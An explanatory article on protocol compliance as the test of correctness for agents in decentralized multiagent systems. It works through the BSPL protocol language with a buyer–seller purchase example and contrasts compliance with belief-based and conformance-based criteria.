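# Protocol compliance as the test of correctness for agents in decentralized multiagent systems

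## What is a decentralized multiagent system, and why ask whether its agents comply?

A multiagent system is a computing system of several interacting agents. An agent is a program that makes decisions and sends messages on behalf of one person or organization, called its principal. Some multiagent systems have a controller that directs the agents. A decentralized system consists of just the agents and their messages, with no controller, so the agents can coordinate only through those messages.

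In 1989 Durfee and Lesser defined a multiagent system as a loosely coupled network of problem solvers that interact to solve problems too large for any one of them. *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) repeats their definition and lists the usual features of such a system: each agent has a limited view, no agent has global control, the data are stored in different places, and the agents run asynchronously. The agents need not be a team with a shared problem, although Durfee and Lesser's wording suggests one. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent can do business even though one wants a lower price and the other a higher one.

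According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), AI agents like these could put groceries in a cart and pay for them by October 2026, and each retailer decided whether to allow them. Google describes its Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for such purchases, as an open standard that lets agents and systems work together across all of commerce.

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) say in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* that compliance is the main test of whether one of these agents is correct. An agent complies if it follows the protocol, the public specification of who may send which message and under what conditions. Much of the work behind this view comes from these three researchers and their colleagues at North Carolina State University and Lancaster University, which matters when they compare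 their own approach with a rival's.

### A purchase in plain words

In their standard example, a buyer requests an item from a seller, and the seller responds with an offer that names a price. The buyer accepts or rejects the offer. If the buyer accepts, the seller delivers the item, and then the buyer pays.

The example has two roles, Buyer and Seller. A role is a part that an agent takes on. Of the six messages, the buyer's agent may send the request, the acceptance, the rejection and the payment, and the seller's agent may send the offer and the delivery. The offer must also concern the item that the buyer requested, and the payment must match the price in the offer.

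Everything else is private. The seller's agent might quote lower prices to repeat customers, and the buyer's agent might accept any quote within its budget. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023), a method for programming such agents, uses these two policies as examples and treats each message as a public decision produced by private reasoning. The reasoning can be of any kind. One agent in *Kiko* uses a few lines of Python to buy anything priced below 20. The agents in *Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) are built on large language models, and they choose a protocol for themselves and enact it to achieve a user's goal. A seller that receives an acceptance cannot tell which kind of program sent it, and the difference does not matter to the sale.

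### Why no program can direct them

In the textbook chapter *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2011) call an agent autonomous if no other agent has direct control over what it does. This is narrower than the meaning in most talk about AI, where "autonomous" means clever or left to run without supervision. They compare two imaginary bidding agents. One takes a list of items from its owner, with a maximum price for each and a minimum reputation for the sellers. The other mines its owner's communications to learn what the owner wants, and picks the auctions itself. The second is far more sophisticated, but the two are equally autonomous. They would lose their autonomy if an auctioneer controlled the bidders and could make any of them bid any amount.

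*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) compares two banking systems to show what follows for engineering. In the first, a single bank keeps databases in different cities. Because the bank owns all of them, it can install software that keeps them consistent as long as each database behaves exactly as specified. In the second, the bank settles a trade with another bank, which has its own internal processes and perhaps conflicting goals. Neither bank can force the other to do anything. The paper concludes that the only recourse is to specify a protocol between the banks and to guarantee correct results on condition that each bank follows it.

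Christie and colleagues observe that applications connecting people and organizations today still run through what is conceptually one central service. Such a service can carry messages, publish rules and punish offenders. In an example from Chopra and Singh, eBay may suspend the account of a bidder who wins an auction and does not pay, but the bidder still decides whether to pay. An institution like eBay is better seen as another member of the system with its own role, as Chopra and colleagues suggest.

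Chopra and Singh also object that whoever runs a central service tends to use its power to make the other parties adapt to it. They concede that a central design could in principle leave the parties just as independent. Because the objection is only about a tendency, it may not persuade a shopper who is happy with one big marketplace. The case of the two banks is harder to dismiss, because neither bank works for the other and no third party owns both.

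### Building an agent without seeing the other side

Agents with different owners usually have different builders. The programmer of the seller's agent cannot read the code of the buyer's agent and often cannot know who the buyers will be. The remedy is loose coupling, which Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, define as minimizing the assumptions that agents make about each other and making those assumptions explicit. For example, a new web browser can fetch pages from an old web server because both follow HTTP, the published rules for requesting pages. Their programmers did not have to consult each other.

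Tight coupling tends to come from private agreements between the teams that build the agents. Suppose two teams agree over the phone that every offer lapses after a day, and both write this into their agents but not into the protocol. Their agents work together. A third team has only the published protocol, so its agent accepts an offer on the second day, and the acceptance fails because the offer is treated as lapsed. Chopra and colleagues call this hidden coupling, and they rule it out by requiring the protocol to contain everything the agents need to agree on about exchanging messages.

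The Universal Commerce Protocol, a current example, is specified through data formats, prose and sample exchanges. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) translated its checkout procedure into a formal language and found an unstated assumption that the shopper's side must wait for the answer to one operation before starting the next. Suppose a shopper's agent changes an order and completes the purchase without waiting. If the network delays the change, the shop may process the completion first, and the order that goes through may not be the one the shopper intended.

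This can go wrong because messages take time to arrive. Under asynchronous messaging, the sender does not wait for the receiver, and the network may deliver a message at any later time. The alternative is synchronous messaging, where the sender and receiver act together on each message. *Langshaw* (2024), which introduces the formal language used in *Strabo*, calls this unrealistic for systems that run over the Internet. Asynchrony also suits agents with independent owners, since neither agent has to pause its own work until the other is ready.

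Decentralization leaves the agents without a common view of events. *Tosca* (2017) describes a setting in which agents share nothing, can convey information to one another only through messages, and may see the same messages in incompatible orders. In a relaxed version of the purchase, also from Chopra and colleagues, the buyer may pay at any time after sending the request, and the seller may ship at any time after receiving it. The payment and the notice of shipment can then cross in transit. If they do, the buyer's record shows the payment sent before the notice arrived, while the seller's shows the notice sent before the payment arrived. Both records are accurate, and no master record puts the two events in a single order. A standard of correctness for these agents therefore has to work with what a single agent has sent and received.

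### Three ways to judge an agent

A correctness criterion is a test that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The owner of an ordinary program writes down what it should do and checks whether it does it. In a decentralized system, the test must determine whether an individual agent is correct, even though its code is private and its partners are unknown. There are at least three possible tests.

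Principals want good outcomes, but an outcome doesn't show whether each agent behaved correctly. If the seller's agent delivers the item and no payment arrives, the sale has failed, but we can't tell from that alone which agent is at fault. Nor does a good outcome show that every agent behaved correctly, since a forgiving partner can make up for a mistake. The parties also disagree about what "good" means. The buyer would like a lower price and the seller a higher one, and a purchase interaction can properly end in a rejection, with nothing bought. Finally, the programmer of the seller's agent needs to check it before it meets its first buyer, when there is no outcome to look at.

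Another tradition looks inside the agent and asks whether it has the right beliefs and goals. Early languages for agent communication took this line, and under one of them an agent was supposed to tell others only what it believed. Chopra and Singh describe a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday. Wednesday passes and nothing comes. Perhaps the merchant sincerely believed it, perhaps the merchant lied, or perhaps the merchant was unsure and wanted to close the deal. The customer received the same message in every case. An audit of the merchant's databases might settle the question, and the law sometimes allows one, but ordinary business does not run on audits. The objection has support beyond one research group. The nine authors of *Research Directions in Agent Communication* disagreed on a good deal, yet Chopra, Artikis and colleagues reached a consensus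 that, in systems open to agents of any make, the meaning of messages must rest on social concepts such as commitments and conventions rather than on mental ones. (Chopra and Singh were two of the nine, so the support is not wholly independent.)

The remaining test is whether the agent followed the public rules. Suppose the buyer's agent requests a ball and the seller's agent, within the same purchase, offers a hat. The seller's agent is at fault, and we can show this using only the protocol and that agent's own record of messages, without seeing its code or guessing at its motives. We also don't need to know how the buyer's agent works, so a programmer can test the seller's agent with made-up requests before a real buyer appears. Of the three tests, only this one works on a single agent with private code and unknown partners.

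Compliance is still a narrow test. A buyer's agent that accepts every inflated offer may comply perfectly, but its principal will still want a better agent. The test is also only as sensible as the protocol's rules. Chopra and Singh consider a protocol in which the merchant ships the goods and then the customer pays, as in the plain-words purchase above. A customer who pays early, say to get the expense into this year's tax deductions, violates that protocol and harms nobody. They respond that designers should constrain agents no more than correctness requires. That seems right, but it shifts part of the burden from the agent to the protocol's designer. Compliance with a badly designed protocol would be just as easy to check, but it would be worth much less.

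### Two claims in one thesis

Chopra and colleagues call compliance "the primary correctness criterion for individual agents" and support this with two claims.

The first claim is that an agent is compliant if it implements the interface for its role. The protocol yields an interface for each role, which serves as a skeleton that the programmer fills in with the principal's private decision making.

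The second claim is that if every agent complies, they will coordinate as desired. In the purchase, this would mean that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can get from a request to a delivery and a payment, or to a clean rejection, even if their companies have never been in contact.

The 2020 paper states both claims in its introduction, as background to a comparison of five languages for writing protocols, and doesn't present either as a theorem. The general idea is older. Chopra and Singh had already written that components which individually follow their roles can work together however their builders implement them. A programmer can hope to secure the first claim without anyone's help, and Christie and colleagues offer a proof that agents built with *Kiko* comply. The second claim depends on the protocol as well as on the agents. Chopra and Singh warn that a protocol with three or more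 roles may have no suitable skeletons, because each message between two agents leaves some other agent unaware of what has happened. The second claim also applies only if every agent complies, and no principal can guarantee that the others' agents will.

The following sections therefore test the two claims separately. They test the first claim against the interface and the software that enforces it, and the second against unreliable networks, faulty protocols, broken promises and agents that stop responding.

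## How does a protocol say who may send which message, and when?

The plain-words description of the purchase doesn't settle whether the seller may follow its offer with a lower one, or whether the buyer may pay before the item arrives. Two programmers who have never met must reach the same answers, so they need a protocol written in a language with an exact meaning. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) introduced such a language, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) then defined mathematically which runs a BSPL protocol allows.

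Many protocol languages list messages in the order in which agents should exchange them. In BSPL, the designer specifies what information each message carries and which parts of it the sender must already have. The order follows from these specifications, and BSPL has no notation for stating it directly.

### The purchase in BSPL

The purchase protocol of Chopra and colleagues looks like this in BSPL. The lines that start with a double slash are comments and not part of the protocol:

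```
Purchase {
  // the parts that agents take on
  role Buyer, Seller

  // what a finished purchase has settled
  parameter out ID key, out item, out price, out decision, out OK

  // the buyer names an item
  Buyer → Seller: Request[out ID, out item]

  // the seller names a price
  Seller → Buyer: Offer[in ID, in item, out price]

  // the buyer agrees and says where to deliver
  Buyer → Seller: Accept[in ID, in item, in price, out decision, out address]

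  // or the buyer declines, which ends the purchase
  Buyer → Seller: Reject[in ID, in item, in price, out decision, out OK]

  // the seller reports where it left the item
  Seller → Buyer: Deliver[in ID, in item, in address, out dropOff]

  // the buyer pays, which ends the purchase
  Buyer → Seller: Payment[in ID, in price, in dropOff, out OK]
}
```

Each line with an arrow is a message schema, a template that gives a message's sender, receiver, name and parameters. An agent makes a message instance by filling in the parameters with values, called bindings. For example, one instance of Request has ID 1 and item fig. The order in which the six schemas are listed does not affect the protocol.

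The word in front of each parameter is its adornment. "In" means the sender must already have the value from an earlier message. "Out" means the sender creates the value by sending this message. The buyer therefore sets the item when it sends the Request. The seller takes the item as given and sets the price when it sends the Offer. The seller may have worked out that price days earlier from a private price list, but it becomes the price for this purchase only when the seller sends the Offer. A third adornment, "nil", which Purchase does not use yet, means the sender must not have a value and does not supply one.

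The word "key" marks ID as the parameter that identifies one enactment, or run, of the protocol. All messages about the same purchase carry the same ID, and for any one ID each parameter can have at most one binding. Chopra and colleagues call this rule integrity. If the Request with ID 1 has the item fig, an Offer with ID 1 and the item jam breaks the rule. The seller that offered a hat in response to a request for a ball also broke it.

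The line that begins with "parameter" lists the parameters of the protocol as a whole, and an enactment is complete once all five have bindings. A rejection binds OK and so finishes the purchase, while an acceptance leaves OK unbound until the buyer pays. The line omits address and dropOff because they are private, meaning that the messages use them but they aren't part of the result.

The adornments on that line show how a protocol connects to others. All five are "out", so Purchase produces every value it needs and can run on its own. Singh's Pay protocol has "in" for both its ID and its amount, so it cannot run until another protocol, perhaps one that ends in a price offer, supplies them. BSPL treats even a single message as a protocol, so designers can build large protocols out of small ones by matching "out" parameters to "in" parameters.

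### The rule for sending

Whether a role may send a message depends on its history, which is everything it has sent and received so far. A role knows a parameter, for a given ID, if some message in its history has that ID and a binding for the parameter. The rule is then:

A role may send a message if the role's history contains, for that message's key, a binding for every "in" parameter and no binding for any "out" or "nil" parameter.

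The "in" parameters must carry the values already in the history. Sending the message binds the "out" parameters, so the sender knows them from then on.

The same rule is short in symbols. Let K be the set of parameters that the role knows for the key value in question, and let I, O and N be the message's "in", "out" and "nil" parameters. The role may send the message exactly when

I ⊆ K and (O ∪ N) ∩ K = ∅.

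Sending a message adds O to the sender's K, and receiving one adds I and O to the receiver's K. A Request with an unused ID always passes, because K is empty for an ID that has not appeared in any message.

Singh calls a message that passes this test viable. The formula in the 2012 paper has a small gap. One clause checks whether an earlier message has the same key parameters, but not whether it has the same key values. Read literally, the formula would prevent a buyer from ever sending a second Request. Singh supplies the missing condition in prose by applying the test "for the given keys", and Christie and colleagues include the comparison of values in their later definitions.

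BSPL needs only three adornments because nothing ever removes a parameter from K. The adornment is "in" if the role knows the parameter both before and after sending the message, "out" if it comes to know the parameter by sending, and "nil" if it knows the parameter neither before nor after. The fourth combination, in which the role knows the parameter before sending but not afterwards, cannot occur.

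The rule restricts only sending. A role can receive a message whenever the network delivers it, and its K grows accordingly. Repeating an identical message does no harm. *Splee*, a 2017 extension of BSPL by Chopra, Christie and Singh, gives the example of a customer who asks for a flower under ID 1. The customer may repeat that request but may not send another that pairs ID 1 with a phone.

The rule also permits messages without requiring them. A seller that has received a Request may send an Offer or do nothing. The rule does not restrict parameter values either. The seller can ask for 10 or 10,000, and an Accept is still an Accept even if the buyer writes "no" in its decision parameter. Singh leaves values unrestricted because a constraint on them would depend on how somebody built the agents. Any such constraint belongs in a separate account of what the messages mean.

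### A run with values

Suppose the buyer wants a fig and picks 1 as the ID, and the seller asks for 10. The table shows the purchase from start to finish. Sending and receiving are separate events, so each message has two rows. The last two columns list only messages about ID 1.

| Event | Buyer's history | Seller's history | Buyer may send | Seller may send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | Request | nothing |
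| Buyer sends Request (ID 1, item fig) | Request | empty | nothing | nothing |
| Seller receives Request | Request | Request | nothing | Offer |
| Seller sends Offer (ID 1, item fig, price 10) | Request | Request, Offer | nothing | nothing |
| Buyer receives Offer | Request, Offer | Request, Offer | Accept or Reject | nothing |
| Buyer sends Accept (ID 1, item fig, price 10, decision yes, address 5 Elm Street) | Request, Offer, Accept | Request, Offer | nothing | nothing |
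| Seller receives Accept | Request, Offer, Accept | Request, Offer, Accept | nothing | Deliver |
| Seller sends Deliver (ID 1, item fig, address 5 Elm Street, dropOff porch) | Request, Offer, Accept | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver | nothing | nothing |
| Buyer receives Deliver | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver | Payment | nothing |
| Buyer sends Payment (ID 1, price 10, dropOff porch, OK paid) | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver, Payment | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver | nothing | nothing |
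| Seller receives Payment | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver, Payment | Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver, Payment | nothing | nothing |

While the Request is in transit, neither side can move this purchase forward. The seller's history is empty, so the seller does not know the item and cannot make an offer. The buyer knows the ID and the item, but it cannot accept or reject anything without a price.

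Once the Offer arrives, the buyer knows the ID, the item and the price, but not the decision, the address or OK. Accept and Reject both now pass the test. Payment fails it because nobody has bound dropOff.

The buyer could have sent Reject at this point, which would have bound both the decision and OK and completed the purchase after three messages. Payment would then fail, because OK is one of its "out" parameters and already has a value. The seller would never learn an address, so it could never send Deliver.

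We can check each row from one agent's side alone. To find out what the seller may send, we need only the protocol and the seller's history.

### Where the order comes from

No line of the protocol puts one message before another. The order in this run, with each side waiting for the other, follows from the "in" parameters. Payment needs dropOff, which only Deliver creates. Deliver needs an address, which only Accept creates. Accept needs a price from an Offer, and an Offer needs an item from a Request.

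Accept and Reject exclude each other for a different reason. Both have the decision as an "out" parameter, which the sender must not already know when it sends the message. Whichever message the buyer sends first binds the decision, so the other then fails the test. The buyer can tell this from its own history because it sends both messages. Singh shows that in a similar purchase without such a shared parameter, the buyer may send both an acceptance and a rejection. That would be odd, but the specification allows it, and a programmer cannot assume that every buyer will have the common sense to avoid it.

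The same mechanism rules out a second, lower offer with the same ID. The price is an "out" parameter of every Offer, and the seller knows it as soon as it sends the first one. The second Offer therefore fails, even if the buyer has not yet received the first.

In the course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh (2025) says that necessary ordering comes from causality, necessary exclusion comes from integrity, and the designer should ignore any other constraint. The hard part is deciding which constraints are necessary. A seller cannot deliver to an address it doesn't have, but Purchase also forbids a buyer from paying before delivery, which is possible in practice.

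Singh's 2011 paper discusses this kind of convention. Customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one, though neither order is necessary. To make payment come first, the designer adds a token that payment creates and delivery requires. The dropOff parameter in Purchase works the same way but imposes the opposite order, so a buyer cannot pay early, even one who wants to, like the customer with the tax deduction.

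A designer who disagrees can replace "in dropOff" in Payment with "in decision". The buyer may then pay at any time after accepting, but still cannot pay after rejecting, because Reject binds OK. However, an early payment would bind all five public parameters, so the enactment would count as complete before the seller had delivered anything.

A protocol can leave the order of some messages open, as in the relaxed purchase, where the payment and the shipment may cross. In BSPL, Chopra and colleagues give the Payment and Shipment messages the same two "in" parameters, the ID and the item. The buyer has both as soon as it sends the request, and the seller has both as soon as the request arrives, so neither has to wait for the other.

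A message can also be necessary without creating any information. Singh's 2012 version of the purchase has a third role, Shipper, which delivers the item. The buyer sends its address to the seller, who passes it on to the shipper in a message whose parameters are all "in", meaning that the seller already knows them. Without this message, the shipper could never send its own delivery message.

### Taking an offer back

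So far the seller is stuck with its offer. Christie and colleagues extend a purchase protocol with a message that lets the seller withdraw. Adapted to the six-message Purchase, the extension adds one schema and changes another:

```
Seller → Buyer: Rescind[in ID, in item, in price, out rescinded]
Buyer → Seller: Accept[in ID, in item, in price, out decision, out address,
                       nil rescinded]
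```

The seller can send Rescind once it knows the price, which is after it has sent the Offer. Suppose it does so in the run above, and the buyer receives both messages before deciding. The buyer now knows that "rescinded" has a value, so it cannot send Accept, which requires it not to know this. It can still send Reject, which has no such condition, and doing so completes the purchase.

"Nil" makes the buyer check that the value of "rescinded" is absent and leaves it absent. With "in rescinded", the buyer could accept only offers that the seller had withdrawn, and with "out rescinded", the buyer would create the value that is supposed to record the seller's withdrawal.

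The buyer may also receive Rescind before the Offer. Because Rescind includes the price, the buyer learns both the price and the withdrawal from it, and may not send Accept. The Offer adds no information when it arrives later, and Accept remains ruled out. A buyer's agent built with *Kiko* never considers accepting, because the software presents only the messages that the agent may currently send.

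The protocol as written still allows the seller to send Rescind after receiving an Accept. The designer can prevent this by adding "nil decision" to Rescind. Neither "nil" helps if the Accept and the Rescind cross in transit, because each agent sends its message before receiving the other's.

Singh originally used "nil" to let either side name the price. The buyer's request has either "out price" or "nil price". If the buyer names a price with "out", the seller's quote has to repeat it. If the buyer sends the "nil" form, the seller does not know a price and has to supply one.

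### Keeping two purchases apart

A buyer may have many purchases open with the same seller. *Hands-on Interaction-oriented Programming*, a conference tutorial (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), shows the histories of a buyer that requests a fig under ID 1 and jam under ID 5. The request for jam arrives first, so the seller knows that ID 5 goes with jam but nothing about ID 1. It can quote a price for the jam without waiting for the older request.

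The sending rule applies to each key value separately, so what happens under ID 5 has no effect on ID 1. The buyer can accept the fig and reject the jam. "Decision" then has two values in the buyer's history, but they do not conflict because they belong to different IDs.

The tutorial also marks the messages that the rule blocks. The buyer may not request an apple under ID 1, because that ID already belongs to the fig, but it may request a second fig under ID 8. The seller may not quote a price under ID 4, because it has not received a request with that ID.

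IDs must be fresh for this to work. The agents in *Kiko* generate long random identifiers. Each message also carries an identifier for the group of agents enacting the protocol, so two shoppers who both pick ID 1 with the same shop don't interfere with each other.

A key may need more than one parameter. In Singh's insurance example, the vendor creates a policy and the subscriber may make any number of claims under it. The policy number and the claim number together form the key for a claim, so each claim gets exactly one response while the policy details stay the same across claims. When two messages have different keys, as the policy and a claim do, Christie and colleagues compare them on the key parameters they share. A claim on policy 7 can use information from the message that created policy 7, even though that message has no claim number.

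BSPL requires any message that uses a parameter to carry the key under which some earlier message produced that parameter. Singh compares a key to a person's identifier in a database, since an age means nothing in a record that doesn't identify the person.

Keys distinguish enactments but do not add participants. In plain BSPL, agents take their roles before the enactment begins, each role belongs to one agent, and each message goes to one receiver, so an auction with several bidders does not fit. Chopra and colleagues designed *Splee* for such cases. It treats roles as parameters too, so a set of agents can be the bidders and the auctioneer can name one of them the winner during the auction.

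### Changing a price that cannot change

Bindings are permanent. Once the seller has offered the fig at 10 under ID 1, the price for ID 1 stays 10. This restriction seems strange in a language meant for business, where prices often change.

Singh makes bindings immutable so that they are never ambiguous or out of date. Suppose the seller could overwrite its price, and sent 10 and then 8. If the messages arrived in the opposite order, the buyer would take 10 as the current price. When bindings cannot change, anything a role has learned remains true, however late it learned it.

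To change the price, then, the seller has to make a new binding under a new key. The designer can add a version number to the key:

```
Seller → Buyer: Offer[in ID key, out version key, in item, out price]
```

The seller offers the fig at 10 as version 1 and later at 8 as version 2. The first offer has the key (1, 1) and the second has (1, 2), so the two prices do not conflict. Both offers stay in the histories, and a buyer that receives version 2 first can tell from the number that version 1 is older. Singh uses a similar device in a bargaining protocol, where each quote has its own identifier in addition to the shared ID, and the seller can send as many quotes as it likes.

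If Accept also has the version number in its key, the decision is unique only for each version, so the buyer may accept both the offer at 10 and the offer at 8. To allow only one acceptance per purchase, the designer can leave ID as the only key of Accept and have the buyer copy the chosen version number into a new, ordinary parameter. But then Accept can no longer have the price as an "in" parameter, because a price has no meaning without its version. BSPL also does not check that the copied number belongs to a real offer, since Singh counts copying from one parameter to another as part of an agent's internal reasoning.

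## When does an agent's behaviour count as compliant?

The rule for sending specifies which messages an agent may send next. Judging the agent's behaviour as a whole also requires considering the messages it receives. Chopra and colleagues cover both by defining an agent as compliant exactly when each of its observations is correct under the protocol. An observation is either an emission (the agent sends a message) or a reception (a message reaches it).

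If an agent makes its observations one at a time, we can write its history as a sequence e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The agent complies if every eᵢ is correct. A single incorrect event makes it permanently noncompliant, because events never leave the history. A buyer's agent that never sends or receives anything complies, since its history contains no incorrect events.

Chopra and colleagues define "correct" through constraints on sending messages, on receiving them and on the protocol itself. They add two constraints on asynchrony, which concern the network more than the agent.

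### What an agent sends

Under emission correctness, we can tell whether an emission eᵢ is correct using only the sender's own history, e₁ to eᵢ₋₁. The BSPL rule for sending meets this constraint because it depends only on the parameters that the sender already knows from its messages.

Whether an agent complies should not depend on the global state, meaning facts that the agent has not observed. Suppose a protocol let a buyer accept an offer only while the seller still had the item in stock. The seller might sell out while the offer was in transit, and the buyer's agent would then break the protocol by accepting, with no way of knowing it. *On Global Types and Multi-Party Sessions* (Castagna, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Padovani, 2012), which takes a rival approach, also treats such rules as flaws. It gives the example of a participant that may send its message only after two others have exchanged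 theirs. The participant cannot learn that they have done so unless somebody tells it through a secret channel.

The constraint also means that compliance cannot depend on future events. If a buyer were allowed to accept only when it would later pay, nobody, including the buyer, could tell at the moment of sending whether an acceptance was correct. A designer who wants the buyer to pay has to express this another way, for instance as a commitment that the acceptance creates.

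The test of compliance excludes an agent's private beliefs and intentions. Suppose a protocol required a seller to quote only prices it believed were fair. Two sellers with identical histories could then send identical offers, and only one would comply.

### What an agent receives

Reception correctness means that receiving a correctly sent message is always correct. Suppose the version of Purchase in which the seller can withdraw its offer also had a rule that the seller must not receive an acceptance after withdrawing. If the seller's Rescind and the buyer's Accept crossed in transit, the seller would break this rule when the Accept arrived, even though neither agent had done anything wrong and the seller could not undo the reception.

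Chopra and colleagues describe such an agent as "corrupted", with no way out. Only the network could have prevented this, by holding back the Accept, and to do so it would have to encode the rules of this purchase. A designer who doesn't want an agent to receive a message at some point must therefore restrict when the other agent can send it, or else allow the two messages to cross and decide what happens next. Receiving a message does not oblige the agent to act on it, so the seller can still ignore the late Accept.

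Therefore, if every agent sends only correct messages, every reception is also correct, and compliance depends only on the rule for sending. The definition is less clear about messages sent incorrectly. If a seller offers a hat in response to a request for a ball, the buyer receives an incorrect message because of the seller's mistake, but a literal reading of the definition could count this against the buyer. Chopra and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming, for simplicity, that agents do not send incorrect messages. It might be better to hold each agent responsible only for the messages it sends.

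### No side agreements

Their remaining constraint, fullness, requires the protocol to contain everything the agents need to exchange information. The two teams violated this constraint when they agreed by phone that offers lapse after a day.

Some agent platforms let an agent tag its messages with a conversation identifier so that the receiver can tell which messages belong together. If the protocol does not govern these tags, the programmers must agree separately on how to use them. A buyer's agent might use one tag for everything it sends to a given seller, while the seller's agent expects a new tag for each purchase. If the buyer bought a fig and then asked for jam, the seller would treat the request for jam as part of the fig purchase. Both agents could follow the protocol and still misunderstand each other. Chopra and colleagues add that a single tag cannot describe one-to-many relationships,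 such as one insurance policy with several claims.

Castagna and colleagues have a similar requirement, though the two camps disagree about much else. They ban covert channels, and a protocol in their language must contain "all and only the interactions used to implement it".

Chopra and colleagues apply fullness only to the exchange of information, not to how agents encode that information or what it means. A buyer and a seller could therefore satisfy every constraint while one reads a price of 10 as dollars and the other reads it as euros.

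### Why not ask what the agent believes?

In KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), an early language for agents, agents were to tell others only what they believed, and the receiver would then believe it too. FIPA (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents) later gave its own language a formal logic of belief and intention. That language drew on France Télécom's Arcol, in which an agent could inform another only of something it thought the other did not already believe.

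Singh argued in 1998 against communication standards that refer to agents' beliefs. When an interaction breaks down, a standard should let us find out which agent failed to follow it. If the standard refers to beliefs, we need to know what each agent believes, and we usually cannot read this from its code. Two programs with identical data structures for beliefs might still act differently because of the rest of their code, so we could not be sure that they believed the same things. Most programs have no such structure, so anyone can claim anything about their beliefs. In practice, then, an agent complies if its designer says it does. Singh compares this to establishing that a program is correct by inserting a comment that says so.

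The belief conditions also forbid messages that are useful in ordinary business. After haggling, a seller's agent may want to close the deal by repeating the agreed price. Arcol would forbid this message because the buyer already believes that this is the price.

Singh proposed basing meaning on public convention instead. A bidder who wins an auction owes the money, whatever they privately intended. Designers can even keep a form of sincerity if they find a public substitute for it. For example, a protocol could require a seller to quote everyone the same price within a given period, and we could check this from the seller's messages.

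The older view made sense for the systems it was developed for. As Chopra and Singh explain in their textbook chapter, some of these early systems helped a person book a train or search a database. The system had to work out what the person wanted, and the person had nothing to gain by misleading it. Other early systems were groups of expert programs that had the same designers and represented knowledge in the same way. A developer who writes every agent can make sure that each one sends a message only when it has the matching belief.

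Agents also need beliefs to make decisions that public rules don't settle, such as whether to rely on a message saying that a parcel will arrive on Wednesday. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* makes a related criticism of the main alternative, which defines messages by the commitments they create. It argues that commitments lack a clear definition and have no connection with how agents reason.

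Defenders of mental attitudes have nevertheless conceded much of what matters for compliance. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* accepts that outsiders generally cannot determine an agent's beliefs and intentions, and bases the meaning of FIPA's messages on social attitudes instead. *Combining mental attitudes* joins a logic of belief, desire and intention to a logic of what is public between the agents. Boella, Damiano and colleagues (2006), in *ACL Semantics Between Social Commitments and Mental Attitudes*, attribute beliefs and goals publicly to roles, which lets them reuse FIPA's logics and software without relying on private mental states. All three proposals add something public, which is the part an outsider could check.

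Chopra and Singh agree that beliefs and intentions are suitable for designing the inside of an agent. Whether commitments are enough for the public side remains open. In a joint paper, Chopra and eight colleagues record that Jones and Artikis considered a social approach necessary but doubted that commitments alone would be enough. The definition of compliance uses neither beliefs nor commitments, so it does not depend on who is right.

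### Checking the design before the agent runs

*Producing Compliant Interactions* (Chopra and Singh, 2006) distinguishes compliance, a property of an agent's execution that we check by monitoring its messages, from conformance, a property of its design. An agent has no history until it runs, so a programmer who wants to find mistakes earlier can check its conformance.

An agent whose design conforms to a protocol may still fail to comply when it runs. In *Interoperation in Protocol Enactment*, Chopra and Singh describe a purchase protocol in which the goods and the payment may come in either order once the customer has accepted an offer. One customer's agent receives the goods, asks about the warranty and waits for the answer before paying. Its design conforms because every path through it ends with no promise outstanding. But the merchant's agent was not built to handle warranty questions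 and ignores this one, so the customer's agent waits forever and never pays. Chopra and Singh conclude that an agent needs both a conformant design and partners with which it can interoperate.

The earlier work sets a stricter standard for compliance than the 2020 definition. In the earlier work, the unpaid purchase is noncompliant because the customer has broken its promise to pay. Under the 2020 definition, the same customer complies because it has merely not sent a message.

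Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *A Priori Conformance Verification for Guaranteeing Interoperability in Open Environments*, also from 2006, worked out a check that a programmer can run on the design alone. They represent both the agent and its role as finite state automata, which are diagrams of states connected by messages. The check starts from the two initial states and follows the diagrams together. For a state s of the agent and the matching state t of the role, it requires

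out(s) ⊆ out(t) and in(t) ⊆ in(s),

where "out" is the set of messages that can be sent from a state and "in" is the set that can be received there. In words, the agent may send only what its role allows, and it must handle everything that its role might receive. Each of these messages must then lead to another matching pair of states.

In the Purchase protocol, a buyer can accept or reject an offer. A buyer's agent that always accepts is compliant, because any seller can handle an acceptance. A buyer's agent that might also make a counteroffer is not compliant, because a seller need not understand one. A seller's agent must be able to handle both acceptances and rejections, so it is not compliant if it can handle only acceptances. A seller's agent that can also handle counteroffers is still compliant, since it will never receive any.

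An agent's compliance cannot be judged just by comparing the conversations it can have with those the protocol allows, although that would be simpler. If the protocol only has to allow all of the agent's conversations, a seller's agent that handles only acceptances passes, even though a buyer who rejects its offer can get no further with it. Requiring the two sets of conversations to be equal is not enough either. Suppose a seller's agent makes an offer and immediately decides at random whether to wait for an acceptance or a rejection. Over many purchases it has exactly the conversations that the protocol allows, but any one buyer may send the answer that it is not waiting for.

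Baldoni and colleagues prove that if each agent passes the check for its own role, the protocol allows any conversation the agents produce together. If each agent also stops only where its role may stop, and can finish whenever its role can, the agents can bring any conversation they start to a legal end. With these two added conditions, the test is stricter than the 2020 definition of compliance, because it rejects a buyer's agent that could never answer an offer.

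Each owner can run the check without seeing anyone else's code. The guarantee assumes that the protocol is sound, meaning that each role can handle every message the others might send it and every conversation has some way to end. It also assumes that the automaton describes the program accurately, and Baldoni and colleagues leave the translation from program to automaton to other work. A seller that meets an unknown buyer usually cannot confirm that the buyer's design passed the check, so it still has to judge the buyer by its messages.

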